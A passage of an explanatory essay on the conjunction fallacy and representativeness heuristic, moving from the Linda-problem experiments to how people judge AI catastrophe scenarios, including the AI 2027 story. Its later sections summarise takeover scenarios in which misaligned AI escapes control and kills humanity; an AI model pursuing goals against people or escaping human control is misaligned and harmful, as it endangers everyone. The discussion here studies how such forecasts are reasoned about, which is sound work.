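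Gigerenzer also thought that heuristics such as representativeness were too vague to test. A researcher can attribute it to representativeness when people underweight base rates, and say that they started from the base rate and adjusted too little when they overweight them. Kahneman and Tversky answered that researchers don't need to define representativeness in advance, because they can measure it by asking people to rank outcomes by resemblance. The formula that Bordalo and his colleagues later proposed partly addresses Gigerenzer's objection.

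The main empirical dispute was about frequency formats. Gigerenzer pointed out that the fallacy rate in the Linda problem falls from about 85% to 20% or less when the question is how many women like Linda are bank tellers and how many are feminist bank tellers. Kahneman and Tversky replied that they had found this effect first. In their 1983 health survey, 65% of participants gave a higher percentage for men who had had a heart attack and were over 55 than for men who had had a heart attack. Only 25% made the error when they estimated how many of 100 men fell into each group, and 11% when they also estimated how many were over 55. Gigerenzer agreed that they were first and said he had always cited them, but noted that they had hardly discussed the result.

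They disagreed about why counting helps. Kahneman and Tversky thought counting makes people notice that one group contains the other. If so, it should help only people who judge both groups. They tested this by asking Stanford students about 1,000 women who fit Linda's description. Among the 36 students who estimated both numbers, 64% obeyed the rule. But when separate groups of about 30 students estimated only one number, the median answers were "13–20" for bank tellers and "more than 50" for "bank tellers and active feminists".

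Gigerenzer did not count this as a fallacy because no individual had given contradictory answers. Kahneman and Tversky compared this to saying that a drug trial can't show one drug is better than another if no patient took both. They were right that the result needs an explanation, whether or not it is a fallacy. Hertwig and Gigerenzer later found the same pattern with seven-letter words. When separate groups made the estimates, the median was 300 for words ending in "ing" and 50 for words with "n" in the sixth place. When the same people estimated both, the medians were 150 and 250, respectively.

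Hertwig and Gigerenzer also showed that the drop from 85% to 20% has more than one cause. Participants gave rankings in most probability versions but estimates in the frequency versions, and this difference alone accounts for about half of the drop. The rest seems to come mainly from the word "probability". When students read about 200 women and estimated how many were in each group, 13% committed the fallacy, compared with 67% when they estimated the probability that one of the same 200 women, chosen at random, was in each group. This gap is hard to explain if counting helps only by drawing attention to a group of definite size.

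### Opponents run an experiment together

Hertwig suspected that Kahneman and Tversky's result with separate groups came from the ambiguous phrase "bank tellers and active feminists". He repeated the experiment in Munich and found the same effect, but it disappeared when he changed the phrase to "bank tellers who are active in the feminist movement". He and Kahneman then agreed to settle the dispute through an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents design the tests together and a neutral colleague collects the data. Barbara Mellers served as the arbiter, and *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001) reports their three experiments.

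Hertwig predicted that the awkward but less ambiguous phrase "bank tellers and are feminists" would remove the effect. Kahneman predicted that it would not. Each participant estimated how many of 100 women like Linda fit one of the descriptions. The experiments differed in how many unrelated "filler" groups, such as high school teachers, participants also had to judge. The average estimates were:

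| Description | Experiment 1 (one filler) | Experiment 2 (no fillers) | Experiment 3 (five fillers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 |
| Bank tellers and feminists | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 |
| Bank tellers and are feminists | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 |

Kahneman's prediction held in Experiments 1 and 3, where the two phrases gave similar results. Hertwig's held in Experiment 2, which he had proposed, and Kahneman called that result a complete surprise. Kahneman suggested that people think more analytically when they have only one description to consider, but admitted that he had thought of this explanation after seeing the data. Hertwig thought the fillers were distorting the comparison. With the five fillers in Experiment 3, the estimate for bank tellers was much lower, while the estimate for "bank tellers and are feminists" barely changed.

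Hertwig conceded that the ambiguity of "and" was only one factor, and Kahneman conceded that the experiments had identified conditions in which people override the heuristic. The results for a second character, a rebellious college dropout called James, were less consistent. People thought he was likely to be an artist and unlikely to be a Republican, but Experiment 1 found no conjunction effect for him with any wording.

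Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, repeated the study online with 1,032 people and no fillers, the condition that had favored Hertwig. The average estimate was 9.9 for bank tellers, 18.8 for "bank tellers and feminists" and 19.6 for "bank tellers and are feminists". This is strong evidence against the idea that the ambiguity of "and" produces the effect for Linda.

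But there was no effect for James. The average was 18.4 for Republicans and about 15 for both versions of "Republicans and artists". Chandrashekar and colleagues suggested James was a weaker stereotype, because people thought 58 of 100 women like Linda were feminists but only 36 of 100 men like James were artists. This explanation fits the heuristic, though they proposed it after seeing the results. The Linda effect is very reliable. In *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a survey of more than 2,000 people, the average rating on a six-point probability scale was 2.43 for "bank teller" and 3.38 for the feminist version. A second wave gave almost the same figures.

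### Money and discussion

The economists Charness, Karni and Levin (2010), in *On the conjunction fallacy in probability judgment*, tested whether the fallacy would persist when people had an incentive to think harder or could consult others. They gave the transparent version to 361 students in California. Some worked alone, while others could discuss the problem in pairs or threes before answering individually. The researchers also told some students that there was a correct answer and that giving it would earn them $4.

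| | Fallacy rate without payment for accuracy | Fallacy rate with $4 for the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 58% | 33% |
| In pairs | 48% | 13% |
| In threes | 26% | 10% |

Even among students who worked alone without the $4, the error rate was 58%, well below the 85% of 1983. It fell to 36% when the researchers left the word "single" out of Linda's description. Discussion helped, but less than it would have if students who saw the answer could always convince the others. A pair would then fail only if both members would have failed alone, so the expected error rate for pairs would be 0.58², or 34%, rather than the observed 48%.

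The effect of the $4 is hard to interpret because telling participants that a correct answer exists is also a hint. Across the literature, payment helps much less. Yechiam and Zeif (2023), in *The effect of incentivization on the conjunction fallacy in judgments*, combined studies covering 3,276 participants and found that on average 45% answered correctly without payment and 55% with it.

Charness and colleagues concluded that the fallacy is of no serious concern for economics. That goes too far, because their participants always saw the two statements side by side. As Tversky and Kahneman had pointed out, people rarely encounter problems that way in real life. A doctor or analyst usually considers one detailed possibility without the simpler one for comparison.

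### Rival explanations

Even if the fallacy is real, something other than resemblance may cause it. The philosophers and psychologists Vincenzo Crupi, Branden Fitelson and Katya Tentori proposed that people report how strongly the evidence supports a hypothesis instead of how probable the hypothesis is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that reading the sketch changes the probabilities as follows:

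| Hypothesis | Before the sketch | After the sketch |
|---|---|---|
| Bank teller | 2% | 1% |
| Feminist bank teller | 0.2% | 0.8% |

The sketch quadruples the probability of "feminist bank teller" and halves that of "bank teller", but "bank teller" is still more probable. Someone who confuses how much the sketch supports each description with how probable the description is will rank them in the wrong order.

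Tentori, Crupi and Selena Russo tested this in 2013 with a description of a person who has a degree in violin performance. People were more likely to commit the fallacy when "gives music lessons" was added to "is an expert mountaineer" than when "owns an umbrella" was added, although owning an umbrella is more probable. This counts against theories in which the fallacy depends on how probable the added detail is. The result doesn't show whether the fallacy depends on support or resemblance, since giving music lessons also fits the stereotype of a violinist.

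Fintan Costello and Paul Watts attribute the fallacy to random error. In their model, people estimate a probability by counting remembered cases, and misread each case with some small probability d. The average estimate is then:

average estimate = (1 − 2d) × true probability + d

The errors raise average estimates of low probabilities. If conjunctions are harder to judge, d is larger for them and their estimates rise more. Suppose the true probabilities are 5% for "bank teller" and 4% for "feminist bank teller", with d at 0.10 for the first and 0.15 for the second. The average estimates are then 14% and 17.8%, so the order reverses. The model also predicts that the errors will largely cancel in P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B), which should always equal zero. Costello and Watts found that people's averages were close to zero, which the representativeness heuristic does not predict. But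 random error doesn't explain why most students in 1983 preferred the argument from resemblance after reading the correct one.

Other researchers have used the mathematics of quantum theory to model the fallacy, because in quantum theory answering one question can change the answer to the next. *Quantum-like Cognition in Process Theories* (2026) shows that a conjunction fallacy requires this kind of interference between judgments, but that non-quantum models can produce it too. Fitting the two probabilities in a problem like Linda's therefore does little to show which model is right.

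## AI scenarios that sound like science fiction

Some people dismiss scenarios of AI catastrophe because they sound like science fiction. Others worry that vivid, detailed scenarios convince people more than they should.

### The argument from science fiction

In *Why Science Fiction Informs How People Think About Science Facts*, the political scientist Daniel Drezner quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green's complaint that the AI safety community seemed to consist of people worried about biased content and "people who saw Terminator too many times". Emma Hoes, who studies public opinion about AI at the University of Zurich, has called existential risks (threats to humanity's survival) "sci-fi doom". *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* calls her wording "totally inappropriate". In 2023 the Washington Post described existential risk from AI as "a purely hypothetical risk"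 that came from the fringes of tech culture, according to *Big bang, low bar*.

These remarks are closer to labels than to arguments. The implied argument is that scenarios of AI catastrophe resemble science fiction, and things that resemble science fiction rarely happen, so AI catastrophe is unlikely. If the conclusion rests only on the resemblance, this is the same mistake as deciding that Mr. X is a librarian because he sounds like one.

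Few people would dispute the first premise. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) write that takeover scenarios "may sound like the plot of science-fiction blockbusters", but they criticize the reasoning. They reviewed 81 academic papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support. They also warn about "if and then" arguments, in which a writer starts with "if AI escaped human control" and soon treats the "if" as settled. That could be a serious fault in a paper whether or not its scenario resembles a film.

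A sceptic can defend the second premise with a base rate. Forecasts of technological doom and of imminent thinking machines form a reference class, a group of similar cases whose record suggests how the next one will turn out. Their record is poor. Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, notes that AI researchers have made bold predictions since the field began. Herbert Simon, one of its founders, predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. A sceptic who cites this record is using the kind of information that people usually neglect.

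But the answer depends on the choice of class. A forecast of AI catastrophe is a doomsday prediction, but it is also a warning by leading researchers about their own technology, and these classes may have different records. Every recorded forecast of human extinction has failed, but that would be true however high the risk had been, because nobody would be left to record a correct one.

Sounding like science fiction lowers a forecast's probability below the base rate only if false forecasts sound that way more often than true ones do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in ten forecasts of radical technological change comes true. If 90% of the false forecasts and 80% of the true ones sound like science fiction, the resemblance multiplies the odds of 1 to 9 by 8/9, and the probability falls only from 10% to 9%. If just 20% of the true forecasts sound like fiction, the probability falls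 to 2.4%. Anyone who argues that a forecast is less likely because it sounds like fiction therefore needs evidence that true forecasts of radical change usually sound ordinary beforehand.

There is some reason to doubt that they do. Grba points out that ideas flow in both directions between science fiction and research, so writers and forecasters often start from the same material. In the 1960s the mathematician Jack Good described machines that improve themselves until they far exceed human intelligence, and fiction has used the idea ever since. AI is now helping people build better AI, which is the first step in that process, though the size of the effect is disputed. According to the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Anthropic's staff estimated in April 2026 that AI made their coding about four times as fast. In a separate study, the research group METR measured a speedup of only 1.04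 to 1.2 times, though it thought those figures were too low.

Good's idea and Simon's forecast both sounded like fiction, but two chosen examples can't establish a likelihood ratio. That would take a long list of old forecasts, each scored for how fictional it sounded at the time and whether it came true.

Anders Sandberg, on Oxford University's Practical Ethics blog, calls the habit of dismissing strange claims at a glance the "silliness heuristic". He accepts that it filters out a lot of nonsense, and that nobody should pay for research into the risks of summoning demons. But he argues that people's sense of what is silly comes from past experience, so it is least reliable for unprecedented risks. "The representativeness bias will always speak against investigating new kinds of existential risks," he writes. His argument supports looking into a strange risk when the stakes are high, but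 it doesn't show that the risk is large.

Sandberg also thinks people avoid taking some ideas seriously because doing so would make them look foolish. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, reports in *Cognitive Biases Contributing to AI X-risk* that, as late as 2018, it was very hard to get academics to acknowledge existential risk from AI in a joint paper because they feared "looking weird".

The opposite error is to treat films as evidence that the danger is real. Studios would have made *The Terminator* whether or not AI was going to be dangerous, so the film's existence has a likelihood ratio of about 1 and should not raise or lower anyone's estimate. Grba accepts that science fiction can supply metaphors for thought experiments, but argues that it can't supply valid forecasts because it is drama written to entertain. An academic interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said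 that the "wonderful stories" in popular books on superintelligence make the subject easy to talk about, but that this doesn't mean the greatest risk lies there.

### How detail persuades

In July 1982 Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability of a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations. The second estimate should have been lower, because it required an invasion as well. Forecasters made the same error with a pair of statements about oil, and students made it with several other pairs:

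| Who judged | Outcome alone | Outcome with a cause added |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasters | Suspension of relations: 0.14% | Invasion of Poland and suspension of relations: 0.47% |
| Forecasters | 30% drop in US oil consumption: 0.22% | Dramatic rise in oil prices and 30% drop in consumption: 0.36% |
| Students | Flood in North America that drowns over 1,000 people: 2.2% | California earthquake that causes such a flood: 3.1% |

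The figures are geometric means, which limit the influence of a few very high answers. Only one of the students' problems is shown, but the others followed the same pattern.

Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people find it easier to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than to judge how likely both are. Suppose there is a 0.2% chance of an invasion, and a 50% chance that an invasion would lead to a diplomatic break. The chance of both is 0.1%, but people think of the 50% more readily, which raises their estimate. Similarly, lawyers in court can make their story more coherent by guessing at a motive, although each guess can only make the story less probable.

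In his 2007 essay *Burdensome Details*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky asked what the forecasters could have done differently, since nobody in either group saw both statements. He answered that they should have been wary of the word "and" and required separate evidence for each added detail. They should also have remembered that the simpler statement covers a break in relations "for any reason", including reasons they had not thought of.

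Yudkowsky warned that evidence for one part of a story is not evidence for the rest. His example was a futurist who describes a nanotechnological war that begins when China refuses to abide by an arms control agreement. Even if there is good reason to expect such a war, the listener should ask how the futurist knows it will be China.

### The case of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a month-by-month story about the arrival of superhuman AI. It was written mainly by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean. In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain automates coding in early 2027, and China steals the company's model. By the end of the year, AI that improves itself has become far more capable than people at every cognitive task. In one ending, the companies keep racing and AI kills almost everyone in 2030 with a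 biological weapon. In the other, OpenBrain slows down and humanity survives.

AI 2027 gives its goal as "predictive accuracy". It argues that writing out the whole story exposes questions that a vaguer forecast would miss, and that concrete predictions let people check later who was right. Eli Lifland, one of its authors, gave another reason for the format in a 2026 interview with the podcast AXRP, saying that a scenario "feels more pressing or real" to readers than an abstract argument. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more engaging.

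Critics have suggested that people took the scenario seriously because it combined a gripping story with research that looked rigorous. Lifland's remark shows that the authors wanted the story to have some of this effect. But they didn't claim that events would happen exactly as described. Lifland said they had tried to make the scenario as plausible as possible at that level of detail, and he put the chance of the AI having the particular goals they gave it at perhaps 10% or 20%.

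He also pointed out that a story made only of likely events would be misleading. If a drastic event has a 3% chance of happening each month, it probably won't happen in any given month. But the chance of at least one such event over two years is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or about 52%. A realistic story therefore has to contain some surprises, even though any particular surprise is unlikely.

The year 2027 was the authors' mode, the single most likely year, but many readers took it as their firm prediction. Their medians, the dates by which they thought there was a 50% chance, were later. In January 2026 the Irish Examiner reported, in *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, that the authors now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s "as opposed to 2027". In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (AI Futures Project, 2026), the authors'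 organization objected that similar articles compared an old mode with a new median.

The forecasts did move later between April 2025 and January 2026. Kokotajlo's median for artificial general intelligence, AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, went from 2028 to December 2030, and Lifland's went from 2031 to January 2035. The AI Futures Project then reported in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that Kokotajlo's median for a fully automated coder had moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. The next update made the group's dates slightly earlier again.

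The authors have also graded their early predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026), they estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* put the overall pace at 70% to 90%. Individual predictions varied:

| Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|
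| 85% on a standard coding test by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| $18 billion in annualized revenue for the leading company in 2025 | About $20 billion |
| $500 billion valuation for the leading company by June 2025 | Reached by October 2025 |
| Leading company 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals | 0 to 2 months ahead of its US rivals |
| China starts merging its AI projects in mid-2026 | No sign of it |

This is a good record for such specific predictions, even allowing for the authors having graded themselves. But it mostly tests the part of the story that extrapolated existing trends. The authors said from the start that their forecasts became much less certain after 2026. Success in predicting revenue and coding is some evidence about the pace of progress, but little evidence about whether AI will turn against people.

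Kokotajlo had also written a scenario in 2021 that correctly anticipated several developments, including export controls on AI chips and training runs that cost $100 million. People pay more attention to a forecaster after a success, when regression to the mean makes the next forecast likely to be less accurate. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander wrote that the team had "no illusions that we'll get as lucky as last time".

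### Multiplying the steps

A story can be improbable even when every step in it is likely. If it has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening given that all the earlier ones have happened, the probability of the whole story is:

0.8¹⁰ = 0.107, or about 11%

The arithmetic is correct but easy to misuse. The 80% has to be the chance of each step *given those before*, and people often judge the steps separately. Suppose there is an 80% chance that AI progress stays fast, and that all ten steps happen if it does and none happen if it doesn't. Each step then has an 80% chance when judged separately, and so does the whole story.

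In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver put Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican nomination at about 2%, by giving him a 50% chance of surviving each of six stages. Trump won the nomination. One surprise doesn't prove that the estimate was wrong, but Silver should have given Trump higher chances at the later stages, because a candidate who survives several stages is probably stronger than he first seemed.

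The other problem is that 11% is the probability of only one route to the outcome. If there are two other routes, with probabilities of 6% and 5%, and none of the three overlap, the outcome has a probability of 22%. Tversky and Kahneman warned in 1983 that judging by scenarios makes an outcome that needs a series of likely steps seem more probable than an equally probable outcome that can happen in many unlikely ways, such as the failure of a careful plan.

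The catastrophe in *AI 2027* depends on only some of the scenario's details. Lifland thinks that misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals that conflict with people's, could get rid of humans in many ways once it is running everything. Doubting the biological weapon is therefore little reason to doubt the ending. Doubting that AI could go from automated coding to superintelligence in a year, or that companies would fail to correct its goals, is a much stronger objection.

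People who disagree about AI risk often disagree about which outcome could happen in many ways. Sceptics think catastrophe requires a long series of steps, any of which could fail, while people who are more worried think this is true of safety. Lifland said the team had tried to write a good ending that did not depend on solving the problem within a few months, but had struggled to make one seem realistic. That may reflect the difficulty of the problem or the limits of the team's imagination.

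### Resemblance or ease of imagining?

Drezner thinks availability explains the influence of science fiction. Few new technologies have threatened the whole world, so people turn to the examples that come to mind, many of which are fictional. Availability explains the use of films as evidence better than representativeness does, but representativeness is a better explanation when someone dismisses a scenario because it looks like typical fiction.

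Detailed scenarios could work through either heuristic. An invasion makes a diplomatic break seem like a natural result, but it also reminds people of a cause they might not have considered. Tversky and Kahneman thought adding a price rise might have had a smaller effect in the oil problem because a large drop in consumption already makes people think of higher prices. Readers have good reason to raise their estimate if a scenario reveals a route to catastrophe they had overlooked. It is a mistake to raise it because the story is vivid, or to think the detailed version more likely than the general one.

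No published study appears to have tested the representativeness heuristic directly on AI scenarios. A good test would ask one group how likely an AI disaster is and ask another how likely the same disaster is with a specific cause. Other groups would rate how typical each version seems and how easily they can imagine it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that describing AI in human terms may make speculative dangers more vivid, but says researchers still need to establish whether this changes how people judge risk.

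Existing experiments test the effect of reading about AI risk at all. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news items about existential risks, others read about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. The existential-risk items raised ratings of AI's ability to cause such catastrophes by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale, the increase was 0.31 points, but it was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

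These effects are small, and participants still thought immediate harms such as misinformation and job losses were more likely than existential ones. Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent evidence that reading about existential risks made people less concerned about immediate harms. But they didn't compare detailed scenarios with vague ones, and a few headlines are very different from a long story like *AI 2027*.

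Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that warnings about extinction have failed to mobilize the public for long. Drawing on earlier research and a test of messages on 1,063 people, they recommend talking about harms closer to people's lives, such as AI's effects on jobs, relationships and mental health. Their results concern what moves people to act, and people can think a catastrophe is likely without acting.
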